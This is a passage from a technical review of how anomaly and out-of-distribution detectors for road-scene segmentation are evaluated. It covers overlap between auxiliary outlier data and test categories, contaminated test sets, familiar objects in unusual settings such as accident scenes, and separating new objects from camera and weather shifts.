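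The evidence is thin, only a few example images. Under the earlier formula for object types, success on four randomly chosen types would still be compatible with failure on up to 53 percent of all types ($1 - 0.05^{1/4}$). The bricks, noise and text also came from wholly negative images, which are easier to reject than an object on a road. Text is not really new to a detector trained on ImageNet-1k either, because that dataset has classes for menus, comic books and websites.

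The same models failed to accurately detect birds on a road, although ImageNet-1k has dozens of bird classes. Having a class in the auxiliary data therefore does not guarantee detection, because the object's size, position and surroundings also matter.

### Changing the auxiliary categories

The most direct test of category overlap is to change the auxiliary categories and keep the test set fixed. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021), which introduced PEBAL, did this with random selections of 1 to 75 percent of the COCO classes, averaged over six runs. Results on Fishyscapes stayed consistent, even with a single class of object that would rarely appear on a road, such as a dining table or a laptop.

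This is good evidence that PEBAL does not need to train on a category to detect it on Fishyscapes, but weaker evidence that it can detect unforeseen objects in general. On Static, where the test outliers are pasted, a detector trained on pasted laptops may have learned to react to the pasting. PEBAL also does much worse on other test sets. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, list its AP as 92.38 percent on Static, 49.14 percent on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.98 percent on RoadObstacle21. They attribute such drops to unfamiliar surroundings, not to unfamiliar object categories.

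*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) warns that results can vary considerably with the choice of auxiliary outliers. It reports similar performance when the detector Mask2Anomaly was trained on two random sets of 300 COCO images. But two random sets from the same collection contain mostly the same kinds of object, so the experiment tests stability across random samples, not the effect of withholding a category.

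Comparing one detector with and without auxiliary data gives another clue. Galesso and colleagues list both versions of RbA:

| Test set | AP without COCO (%) | AP with COCO (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the gap to 100 percent closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static, public part | 59.1 | 75.5 | 16.4 | 40 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | 61.0 | 70.8 | 9.8 | 25 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 8.4 | 60 |
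| RoadObstacle21 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 7.2 | 60 |

The largest gain in points is on Static, which fits the idea that overlap helps. But RbA had more room to improve there, and it closed a larger share of the gap on both sets of real photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan. Static also differs from the other sets in that its objects are pasted into the images. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from shared categories.

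### Cars, roads and sky in the auxiliary data

Auxiliary "outliers" can also contain inliers. ImageNet-1k has classes such as cab and streetcar, and many of its photographs show sky, vegetation or road behind the main object. Labeling every ImageNet pixel as an outlier therefore gives the detector contradictory labels for the same content.

A simple model can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of road-scene and ImageNet pixels. If a type of content makes up a share $f_R$ of the road-scene pixels and $f_N$ of the ImageNet pixels, the outlier probability that best fits the labels is

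$$P(\text{outlier}) = \frac{f_N}{f_N + f_R}$$

Bevandić and colleagues (2018) estimate that cars appear in almost every road image but in only about one in 100 ImageNet images, because about 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are car-like. If cars fill the same share of every image they appear in, the formula gives them an outlier probability of about 1 percent, which does little harm. Backgrounds are a bigger problem. For example, if sky filled 5 percent of ImageNet and 15 percent of road scenes (invented figures), its outlier probability would be 25 percent.

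In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues reduced this noise by using only the part of each ImageNet photograph inside the box that annotators had drawn around the main object. With pasting in both cases, the change had these effects:

| Auxiliary data | mIoU on WildDash (%) | AP on pasted animals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet photographs | 43.68 | 45.96 |
| Object boxes only | 47.17 | 46.83 |

The boxes helped ordinary segmentation far more than outlier detection. The network's class output was trained only on road images, so contradictory labels could harm it only through the features it shares with the outlier output. Bevandić and colleagues explain that removing most of the background makes outlier detection easier to learn and leaves more of the network's capacity for segmentation. A comparable network trained without outliers reached an mIoU of 49.07 percent, so the boxes recovered about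 two thirds of the drop in mIoU.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Only 544,546 of the 1,281,167 training images have boxes, so the second network trained on fewer images and used each one about five times instead of twice.

COCO outlines its objects, so researchers training later detectors can paste an object without its background. They also discard images that contain Cityscapes classes. This probably removes many photographs of kites and skis, because these objects usually appear with people, who are a Cityscapes class. Liu and colleagues kept 46,751 images for RPL, while *RbA* (2022) reports about 40,000 and draws only 300 of them for each training run. Detectors described as "trained on COCO" can therefore have been trained on quite different sets of outliers.

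Auxiliary data can also be too easy. *ATOM* (2020) points out that a large collection may contain some inliers as well as many obvious outliers, from which a detector learns little about borderline content. It therefore trains mainly on images that the current model gives an intermediate score.

### Test outliers that are really inliers

Test sets can contain the same kind of noise, and there it distorts the score directly. *In or Out?* checked the outlier sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet-1k classifiers. An image counts as an outlier for these classifiers only if no object from any of the 1,000 classes is visible, even in the background. The paper's authors inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored unclear cases. Some of the results were:

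| Outlier test set | Content | Images with an ImageNet-1k object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes and environments | 59.5 |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | Classes chosen by distance in a word hierarchy | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-O | Images that a classifier confidently mislabels | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs screened by human labellers | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

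Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning an outlier class overlaps with a known one. For instance, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has "hay". Other contamination is incidental, such as a plate beside a table knife or an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky. Comparing class names can reveal categorical contamination, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at the images.

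Contamination penalises good models. In one example, a strong network correctly labelled the oranges behind a flying fox with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" for the same image with low confidence, and this was counted as a correct rejection.

The paper's error measure is the share of supposed outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of inliers. (This reverses the FPR95 used for segmentation, where the errors are wrongly flagged inliers.) If a fraction $c$ of the test set consists of hidden inliers, the measured error is

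$$e_{\text{measured}} = c\,a + (1-c)\,e$$

where $a$ is the share of hidden inliers that the detector accepts and $e$ is its error on real outliers. On Species, $c$ is 0.57. Even a detector that rejects every real outlier would have a measured error of 54 percent if it accepted 95 percent of the hidden inliers. If two detectors have the same $a$, the difference between them shrinks to 43 percent of its true size.

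Cleaning the sets had the expected effect. On Species, error fell by 25.6 points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 points for a Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector's lead in the main comparison therefore grew by 7.6 points, and the ranking did not change.

To replace the contaminated sets, the paper introduces NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes. The authors checked each image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them which ImageNet classes it might contain. They removed every image that showed part of an ImageNet object or something that might be one.

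Segmentation tests can have the same fault. Bevandić and colleagues labelled every pixel of the LSUN photographs as an outlier for their whole-image test. LSUN includes outdoor views of bridges, towers and churches, so some of those pixels presumably show sky and buildings, which are Cityscapes classes. A detector that correctly treated those pixels as known would have lost average precision.

### Harder outliers and simpler ones

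A clean test set can still miss difficult content. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for outliers in the ImageNet-1k validation set. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. Two annotators judged each image using evidence including a reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined for disputed cases. They confirmed 655 images as outliers, found a known class in 962 and could not settle 980.

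Even explicit human labels were unreliable. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of these images as showing no ImageNet-1k class, but 197 of those 474 contained a known object.

The 655 outliers are hard to reject. No combination of classifier and detector had an error below 51 percent, and the best detector for one strong network made 3.8 times as many errors as on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that outliers from other collections may differ from ImageNet in general appearance, which a detector can exploit, while these images went through the same collection process as the inliers. But people had originally mistaken them for known classes, and more than half are close relatives of those classes. The set therefore measures performance on near neighbours better than on unforeseen objects in general.

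Even with web-scale pretraining, the best ordinary classifier accepted 64.4 percent of the outliers. It used features from DINOv3, a network pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. This result measures the difficulty of the test but not the effect of overlap, because it doesn't show how many of the outlier categories were in the pretraining data.

Detectors can also fail on images that contain almost nothing. *In or Out?* provides 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10 percent of the images. Three detectors that use network features, including Mahalanobis, failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one of these networks, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. A camera fault could produce such images, so a test set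 for unforeseen content should include them, with their results reported separately.

### Auditing the overlap

An overlap audit lists every outlier category in the test set and looks for it in the detector's auxiliary data. The following examples use outliers from RoadAnomaly21 and ADE-OoD:

| Test outlier | ImageNet-1k class | COCO class | Pascal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | Yes | Yes | No |
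| Cow | Close match ("ox") | Yes | Yes |
| Piano | Yes | No | No |
| Kite | No (its "kite" is a bird) | Yes | No |
| Pizza cutter | No | No | No |
| Disc golf basket | No | No | No |

The kite example shows why the auditor should compare definitions and example images as well as names. An object missing from the class list may still appear in the images, such as a pizza cutter next to a pizza. The auditor should either put close matches such as "ox" in a separate group or count them first as seen and then as unseen, to check whether the conclusion changes.

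Whether a category counts as seen depends on the detector. A piano is a seen category for a detector trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on COCO. If a detector used only 300 filtered images, the auditor should check those images instead of the full class list. For some vision-language detectors, the auditor should also check the vocabulary. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe NegLabel, which compares an image with the known class names and with a large pool of other words. If the pool contains "elephant", the detector has a name for an elephant even without an auxiliary photograph of one.

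The next step is to score seen and unseen categories separately against the same inlier pixels. Average precision is a poor choice for this, because the two groups will rarely have the same share of outlier pixels. It is simpler to fix one threshold, such as the one that wrongly flags 1 percent of inlier pixels, and compare the share of outlier pixels found in each category. A version of the detector without auxiliary data should go through the same test. These numbers are invented for illustration:

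| Detector | Seen categories, pixels found (%) | Unseen categories, pixels found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without auxiliary data | 60 | 50 |
| With auxiliary data | 90 | 70 |
| Gain (points) | 30 | 20 |

The trained detector finds 20 points more in the seen categories than in the unseen ones. The gap was already 10 points before it trained on auxiliary data, so the seen objects were easier to detect. The other 10 points are the estimated benefit of training on those categories. Detection in the unseen categories rose by 20 points, and this is the gain that carried over to new objects.

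*In or Out?* similarly compared a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k with one that was not. It found no clear sign that the pretraining particularly helped with outlier classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k.

A small number of categories makes the estimate uncertain. Suppose each group has 10 categories and the gains vary between categories with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

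$$15\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

A difference of 10 points would not be convincing. With 40 categories per group, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points. More photographs of the same 10 objects would reduce it much less.

If the gains are equal in both groups, the detector may have learned to reject new objects in general. But if the test uses pasted outliers, the detector may be reacting to the editing, which is the same in both groups. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison on unedited photographs.

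Researchers who can retrain the detector can remove most of the difference in difficulty between seen and unseen categories. They can split the auxiliary categories into two halves, train one detector on each half, and test both detectors on all the categories. Each category is then seen by one detector and unseen by the other, so easy objects no longer favour the seen group. This works only for data that the researchers control. If a backbone's pretraining images are unpublished, the categories it was exposed to remain unknown and are the same for both detectors.

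## Testing familiar objects in unfamiliar settings

A person in a living room, a pedestrian lying on the road, a crashed car and a fallen tree all fit Cityscapes classes, but training images rarely show them that way. Benchmarks cover familiar objects in unfamiliar settings less than any other combination of object and setting. In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues pointed out that even Vistas lacks people in unusual poses, crashed vehicles and fallen trees. They called for test sets with "inlier objects in outlier context".

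Showing a person in a living room changes only their surroundings, while showing them lying down also changes their outline. A crash can change the object itself, so a test builder needs a rule for which parts of a damaged object still count as that object. For example, a bumper ten metres from the wreck may no longer count as "car".

### Why the correct answer is disputed

Under the class-list rule, all four examples are inliers and the known label is correct. The argument for flagging them anyway is that a network may have learned a class only in its usual settings, so its label is less reliable elsewhere. Definitions do not settle whether these objects are anomalies. Huang and colleagues call a fallen tree an obstacle rather than an anomaly, yet their own taxonomy puts obstacles on the road in the broad category "anomaly" because of their location.

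Each possible scoring rule suits a different purpose:

| Accepted answer | Suitable for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known label only | Testing whether a vehicle still recognises people and cars | Counts a useful warning as an error |
| Flag only | Finding unusual scenes for review or further training | Counts correct recognition as an error |
| Either | Checking for mistakes that come without a warning | Cannot tell recognition from rejection |

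These rules conflict on the indoor group photo from WildDash. The benchmark accepts either "person" or void for the people in it, but Bevandić and colleagues counted them as outliers in their strict 2018 evaluation. Their segmentation model that was also trained on indoor scenes treated these people as inliers, which lowered its score. The detectors trained against ImageNet flagged them as outliers, which counted as correct.

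The effect on the 2018 scores was probably small. If the people fill 30 percent of the photo and the test has ten negative images of equal size, they make up 3 percent of the outlier pixels, and a detector that misses only those pixels loses less than 3 points of AP. In a test set built for known objects in strange settings, such pixels would make up most of the content, and the choice of rule could reverse the ranking of detectors.

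### Four people in an indoor photograph

In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues compared their two-head model, which has two outputs, with a single-head model that has the same feature extractor and training data. The single-head model has only the class output, which was trained to give all classes equal probability on outlier pixels. It flags a pixel as an outlier when no class reaches a probability of 0.5.

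On the indoor photo, the two-head model rejected the entire image, while the single-head model labelled the four people and rejected the rest. This may be because a clear human figure can push the single-head model's "person" probability above 0.5 in any room, whereas the two-head model's separate outlier output can respond to the room itself. One photo is not enough to confirm this explanation.

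Because the scoring rule is lenient, the two models score similarly despite this difference in behaviour. The two-head model reached an mIoU of 54.3 percent on the negative images and the single-head model 52.8 percent.

Whether a vehicle is better served by labels for familiar objects or by rejection of the whole image depends on the situation. If a car is entering a garage with four people in it, the planning software can use the "person" labels to locate them and allow for the fact that they may move. Rejecting the whole image gives the car a reason to stop or hand over control, but leaves the software unable to distinguish the people from the shelves behind them. If the camera has come loose and points into the cabin, rejecting everything is better because even correct labels provide no information about the road.

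The choice between a class label and an outlier label arises partly because the two outputs are merged. In the two-head model, the outlier output overrides the class output wherever the outlier probability exceeds the threshold, but the network still computes a class for those pixels. A vehicle could use both outputs and treat the region as a probable person in an unfamiliar scene. The class output was trained only on road images, so the reliability of its labels indoors would first have to be tested.

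### How surroundings change a network's output

The more an unusual setting raises the risk of a wrong label, the more justified a flag is. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested this risk with object detectors, networks that draw labelled boxes around objects. They cut an elephant out of one photograph in COCO, the dataset whose classes the detector had learned, and pasted it at many positions in a living-room photograph from the same dataset. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also missed or relabelled other objects in the room, such as a cup and a book.

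For 29 images, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. Under a loose matching rule that required an average overlap of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6 percent of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the share was 4.5 percent, so most of the effect involved some overlap with those objects. These figures don't measure how often the detector missed the pasted object itself.

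Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that hard edges from pasting may contribute to the errors. Unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot be the only cause, because copying an object within its own image also caused errors, but those copies have cut edges too.

In another of their examples, changing only the background, without adding an object, changed how a detector labelled a partly visible cat. The detector first labelled the cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label, but blanking the background inside the box as well corrected it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

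Position can matter even when the object suits the scene better. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inpainted robots at random positions on a road and prompted Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, to find any "object on the street". The misses clustered in particular regions of the image. But an object's position on the road also determines how far away it seems, so the clusters may partly reflect distance.

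For segmentation, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, did the reverse and removed objects. They worked with ADE20k images, erased one object at a time, filled the gap by inpainting and checked the labels in the rest of the image. For a class $c$ and a removed object $r$, they computed

$$AR(c,r) = \frac{\text{images in which the IoU of } c \text{ changes by at least } \alpha}{\text{images that contain both } c \text{ and } r}$$

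where $\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. Removing cars changed the IoU of "road" in 21 percent of images and that of "sidewalk" in 22 percent. The network had apparently learned to use cars to tell the two surfaces apart. Some other dependencies are reasonable. Without its plant, for example, a pot looks like a rubbish bin, and removing the plant affected "pot" in half of the images.

Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting faults cannot explain these results, because most removals had little effect and strong effects appeared only for certain pairs of classes. The 21 percent figure counts improvements as well as losses, so it is not a failure rate.

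They also compared real photographs with and without cars, using the original network and one that had trained on additional images with objects removed:

| Training images | Road, with cars (IoU, %) | Road, without cars (IoU, %) | Sidewalk, with cars (IoU, %) | Sidewalk, without cars (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 68 | 67 | 40 |
| Original and edited | 86 | 72 | 65 | 46 |

The 149 photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual paths or surfaces. But training on the edited images helped only where cars were missing, which suggests that dependence on context causes part of the gap, though most of the gap remained after this training.

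In a smaller experiment with only three classes (car, road and sidewalk), Shetty and colleagues trained a network only on images that contain at least two of them. On test images with a single class, its mIoU was 52 percent, compared with 67 percent for a network trained on all images. Its mIoU was also lower on test images with several classes (71.3 compared with 79.7 percent), probably because its training set had a third fewer images. About half of the 15-point drop on single-class images may therefore be unrelated to context.

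### Accident scenes and unusual poses

The closest existing test of crashed cars and fallen riders is DADA-seg, which Zhang, Yang and Stiefelhagen (2020) introduced in *ISSAFE*. It has 313 video sequences of traffic accidents, with one labelled frame each. The annotators kept the 19 Cityscapes classes, so an overturned truck is still labelled "truck" and a network gets no credit for flagging it as unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 networks trained on Cityscapes. The best had an mIoU of 80.6 percent on Cityscapes and 24.9 percent on the accidents.

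That drop does not isolate the effect of unusual poses and damage. The videos come from many cameras, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept sequences with motion blur, poor exposure and weak light. Each sequence has 10 frames from before the accident and 30 from during it. The labelled frame is the eleventh, which shows the start of the accident, when many of the vehicles have presumably not overturned yet.

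Results by class help separate the causes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation of Accident Scenes*, tested a network trained on Cityscapes and one trained on five datasets of ordinary street scenes:

| Class in DADA-seg | Trained on Cityscapes (IoU, %) | Trained on five datasets (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 69.2 | 93.2 |
| Road | 58.0 | 84.9 |
| Building | 39.9 | 68.3 |
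| Car | 47.3 | 73.9 |
| Motorcycle | 6.6 | 34.8 |
| Rider | 4.5 | 26.8 |
| Person | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Bicycle | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Mean over all classes | 23.6 | 40.7 |

An accident does not change the sky or most buildings, so the low scores for these classes in the first column must come largely from differences in cameras, places and image quality. Training on more varied images recovered much of the lost accuracy without labelled accident scenes. The second network also adjusted its features to the statistics of the accident images, but this explains little of the gain, since a network trained on Cityscapes with the same adjustment reached only 25.5 percent.

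"Person" and "bicycle" barely improved. This is consistent with a separate problem with poses and damage, but people and bicycles are also small and easily blurred in dashcam video. Annotators could help test whether poses and damage matter by labelling an early and a late frame of each sequence, since the camera and street would stay nearly the same while the road users changed from ordinary positions to unusual ones.

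Even everyday postures affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several pedestrian detectors missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. They also missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road. These detectors draw boxes instead of labelling pixels, but the result shows that "person" is too broad a category for a test of poses.

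### A paired test for known objects

The studies above change the setting along with other things, such as object edges, cameras or the number of training images. A paired test compares the same object in a usual and an unusual setting and keeps everything else as similar as possible:

1. Photograph each object twice with the same camera, distance and light. For example, a motorcycle can stand in a lane and then lie on its side in the same spot.
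2. If staging is unsafe or impractical, edit the object into both settings. Include an edited control in which the object moves to another plausible place in its usual pose. The earlier control set with objects moved within one image chose positions at random, so it cannot separate editing from odd placement.
3. Keep a version of each scene without the object. If the network still outputs the object's class there, the surroundings alone produce the label. Hard-ImageNet, an image classification benchmark described in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), makes a similar comparison.
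4. Record the class label and the outlier score separately, before the system merges them. Set the threshold for flagging beforehand on ordinary street images.
5. Check the labels in the rest of the scene as well, because moving or removing one object can change the labels of others.

The following example uses invented results for 100 motorcycles. An object counts as correctly labelled if most of its pixels are labelled "motorcycle", and as flagged if most of its pixels exceed the threshold.

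| Version | Right label, not flagged | Right label, flagged | Wrong label, flagged | Wrong label, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, original photograph | 88 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Upright, moved by editing | 80 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| On its side, same editing | 42 | 14 | 20 | 24 |

Editing alone lowers the number of correct labels from 92 to 89 and raises the number of flags from 7 to 14. Laying the motorcycle on its side lowers correct labels from 89 to 56 and raises flags from 14 to 34. The edited control is needed to separate the 7 additional flags that come from the editing from the 20 that come from the unusual pose.

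The last row also shows how the score depends on the scoring rule. If only an unflagged correct label counts, the system succeeds on 42 motorcycles. If only a flag counts, it succeeds on 34, and if either counts, on 76. The remaining 24 motorcycles got a wrong label and no flag, so they are failures under every rule. Publishing all four columns lets readers apply the rule that suits their purpose.

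To judge whether a difference could be chance, count the objects whose label changes between the two edited versions. Suppose $b = 36$ motorcycles lose the right label and $c = 3$ gain it. With $n = 100$ pairs, the standard error of the 33-point drop is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{39 - 10.89}}{100} \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

The drop is thus clearly larger than chance would explain. This calculation requires 100 different motorcycles in different scenes.

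## Separating new objects from changes of camera, weather and place

A paired test keeps the camera, light and street the same, but most outlier benchmarks do not, so domain shift can distort their scores. If the outliers come from a different source than the inliers, such as the web, a detector can succeed by recognising the source. If the whole test set comes from an unfamiliar source, the detector may also flag ordinary roads and houses, making the real outliers hard to tell apart from the false alarms.

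### A detector that rejected the camera

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues trained a detector to separate Cityscapes images from ImageNet photographs and ran it on the Vistas validation images. It flagged 93.76 percent of all pixels as outliers, although the images show ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute this to Cityscapes being recorded with a single camera. When all inliers come from one camera, the detector can separate the two training sets by that camera's colours and sharpness, without learning anything about objects.

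A second detector, trained on Vistas instead, flagged 0.01 percent of the pixels in Cityscapes test images and 99.99 percent of the pixels in Pascal photographs without Cityscapes classes. But its AP was only 13.14 percent on large Pascal animals pasted into Vistas scenes, which is close to chance because each animal covers at least 10 percent of its image. Like the other detectors trained without pasting, it had apparently learned to classify the scene as a whole.

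In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues changed the road images used to train their two-head model and kept the auxiliary outlier data fixed:

| Road images in training | Whole outlier images, AP (%) | Pasted animals, AP (%) | Known classes on WildDash, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 66.57 | 13.85 | 11.12 |
| Vistas | 99.25 | 46.83 | 47.17 |
| Both | 99.29 | 53.68 | 47.78 |

Chance performance in the first results column is 50 percent. The Cityscapes version did little better because it also classified the ordinary WildDash images as outliers, so its low AP does not show that it missed the outlier images. Vistas also has about six times as many training images as Cityscapes (18,000 and 2,975), so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Variety probably matters by itself, since Zendel and colleagues improved segmentation on WildDash using a subset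 of Vistas no larger than Cityscapes.

Even the Vistas version produced many false alarms. Bevandić and colleagues explain that it treated some strongly shifted WildDash images as being just as foreign as the animals pasted into them, which limits the AP that any such detector can reach.

The class-list rule counts these false alarms as errors. But many of the Cityscapes version's alarms were probably useful warnings, because it also labelled the images poorly, with an mIoU of 11.12 percent. A test should therefore record whether the class label was correct at each alarm, as with the altered WildDash scenes.

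### Tracing losses to a cause with hazard tags

WildDash tags its images with ten visual hazards and grades each as absent, low or high. Its website computes the impact of a hazard from a model's scores $m$ on the three groups of images:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\min(m_{\text{low}},\, m_{\text{high}})}{\max(m_{\text{none}},\, m_{\text{low}})} - 1$$

A positive impact counts as zero. If a model has an mIoU of 40 percent without overexposure, 38 percent with a little and 26 percent with a lot, the impact is $26/40 - 1 = -35$ percent. This is a relative loss, equal to a drop of 14 percentage points.

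Bevandić and colleagues published these impacts for their two-head and single-head models of 2019:

| Hazard | Two-head model (%) | Single-head model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | −35 | −24 |
| Underexposure | −25 | −30 |
| Lens distortion | −22 | −7 |
| Blur | −14 | −11 |
| Unusual road covering, such as snow or leaves | −14 | −13 |
| Visible bonnet or mirrors of the camera car | −14 | −10 |
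| Dirty or reflecting windscreen | −9 | −6 |
| Unusual members of a class | −8 | −7 |
| Rain, snow or fog in the air | −3 | 0 |
| Objects partly hidden or cut off | −3 | −5 |

The two models have almost the same mIoU on ordinary images overall (43.8 and 43.3 percent), but the tags show that they fail under different conditions. The two-head model loses part of its score because it tends to reject whole images that are overexposed or distorted, and better recognition of road classes alone would not fix this.

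Tags also help developers decide which training data to collect. The three panoptic models on the WildDash leaderboard lose 7 to 15 percent to overexposure but 33 to 39 percent to windscreen faults, so they would benefit more from extra images taken through wet or reflecting glass than from extra overexposed ones.

Random variation alone produces losses in these numbers, because the formula divides the worse of two scores by the better of two. Scores of 40, 44 and 42 percent for no, low and high blur give an impact of −4.5 percent, although the model did better with strong blur than without any. This effect is stronger when the groups of images are small. Hazards also occur together, for instance when low sun overexposes the image and lights up dirt on the windscreen. A tag therefore shows where a model loses accuracy, but a controlled comparison is needed to establish the cause.

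### The same Indian streets after two kinds of training

ISSU, the dataset of Indian roads, allows such a comparison. Laskar and colleagues trained each detector once on Indian images and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same photographs, so the outliers, their sizes and the light were identical. The two training sets are similar in size.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer detector. SAFe uses DINOv3, a large pretrained network, without changing it, and estimates how probable its features are under each known class. It then averages the resulting scores over image segments and suppresses them wherever a text-prompted model finds road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

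| Detector | Scored area | AP, Indian training (%) | AP, Cityscapes training (%) | FPR95, Indian training (%) | FPR95, Cityscapes training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with auxiliary data | Whole image | 79.1 | 56.4 | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| RbA with auxiliary data | Road only | 95.8 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 68.9 |
| PixOOD | Whole image | 20.3 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 73.7 |
| PixOOD | Road only | 93.1 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
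| SAFe | Whole image | 58.8 | 32.1 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| SAFe | Road only | 95.8 | 93.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

RbA's FPR95 over the whole image rises about twentyfold, but with a threshold that flags 5 percent of inlier pixels, the Cityscapes version still finds 78.9 percent of outlier pixels, down from 95.9. Laskar and colleagues explain that the remaining outliers are hard cases. Finding 95 percent of outlier pixels requires a threshold so low that it also flags most of the known content.

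They also report that shift matters less on the road alone, because roads look much the same everywhere. The results for PixOOD and SAFe barely change, which fits this claim, but RbA fits it poorly because its Cityscapes version still flags 68.9 percent of road pixels at 95 percent recall.

SAFe's FPR95 over the whole image does not rise after Cityscapes training, and at 16.9 percent it is far below RbA's 80.7 percent. But its AP falls by almost half and stays below RbA's. SAFe thus separates the hard outliers from most known content, but some known content still gets very high scores, which lowers precision. The low FPR95 may not be due entirely to the features, because suppressing five common background classes also removes many possible false alarms. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

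Lighting and weather can have a similar effect. Laskar and colleagues tested detectors trained on Indian images on photographs taken in clear daylight and on others taken at night, at dawn, or in rain or fog. From the first set to the second, RbA's AP fell only from 79.6 to 75.4 percent, but its FPR95 rose from 3.4 to 74.4 percent. For a version of PEBAL, FPR95 rose from 3.7 to 16.9 percent. The two sets show different objects, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between training sets, as is their test with a cheaper dashcam.

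### Whether robustness and detection conflict

A road-scene model should recognise a car in fog as a car and still flag a bathtub in fog as unknown. These aims can conflict during training. Training for robustness teaches a network to disregard unfamiliar appearance, which may be what distinguishes an unknown object. Training on auxiliary outliers teaches it to react to unfamiliar appearance, so it may also react to a car in an unusual colour.

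Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, measured both abilities on two test sets. ACDC-POC has 200 photographs taken in bad weather or at night, with inpainted outliers. MUAD's 240 test images are synthetic. All the networks in this table have the same basic design and trained on Cityscapes:

| Training | ACDC-POC, AP (%) | ACDC-POC, FPR95 (%) | ACDC-POC, mIoU (%) | MUAD, AP (%) | MUAD, FPR95 (%) | MUAD, mIoU (%) |
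|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Colour changes and blur, for robustness | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| RobustNet, for robustness | 4.4 | 62.7 | 47.4 | 2.3 | 58.6 | 32.2 |
| PEBAL, for detection | 20.7 | 14.4 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 47.6 | 29.1 |
| RPL, for detection | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| Method of Gao and colleagues, for both | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

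The conflict between segmentation and detection is clearest with simple colour changes and blur, which improve segmentation on ACDC-POC but harm detection. Some other methods show little or no conflict. RobustNet improves all three measures on MUAD, and RPL gains 74 points of AP on ACDC-POC while losing half a point of mIoU.

Gao and colleagues argue that existing methods fail to separate the two kinds of change because they vary the weather or style of the whole image but not the look of individual known objects. To address this, they paste the outline of an unknown object into a label map of a street. An image generator then draws the entire scene from that map with a new time of day or weather, so known and unknown objects change appearance together.

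A loss function teaches the network to treat them differently. Let $u_i$ be the outlier score of a known pixel in an original image, $u_c$ that of a known pixel in a generated image, and $u_o$ that of an outlier pixel in either. For margins $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the loss adds up these terms over many pixels:

$$\max(\lambda_1 - (u_o - u_i),\,0) + \max(\lambda_2 - (u_o - u_c),\,0) + \max(\lambda_3 + (u_c - u_i),\,0)$$

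The first two terms push the scores of outliers above those of known content in both original and generated images. The third compares the scores of known pixels in an original image and its generated counterpart, and it grows when the new appearance raises those scores.

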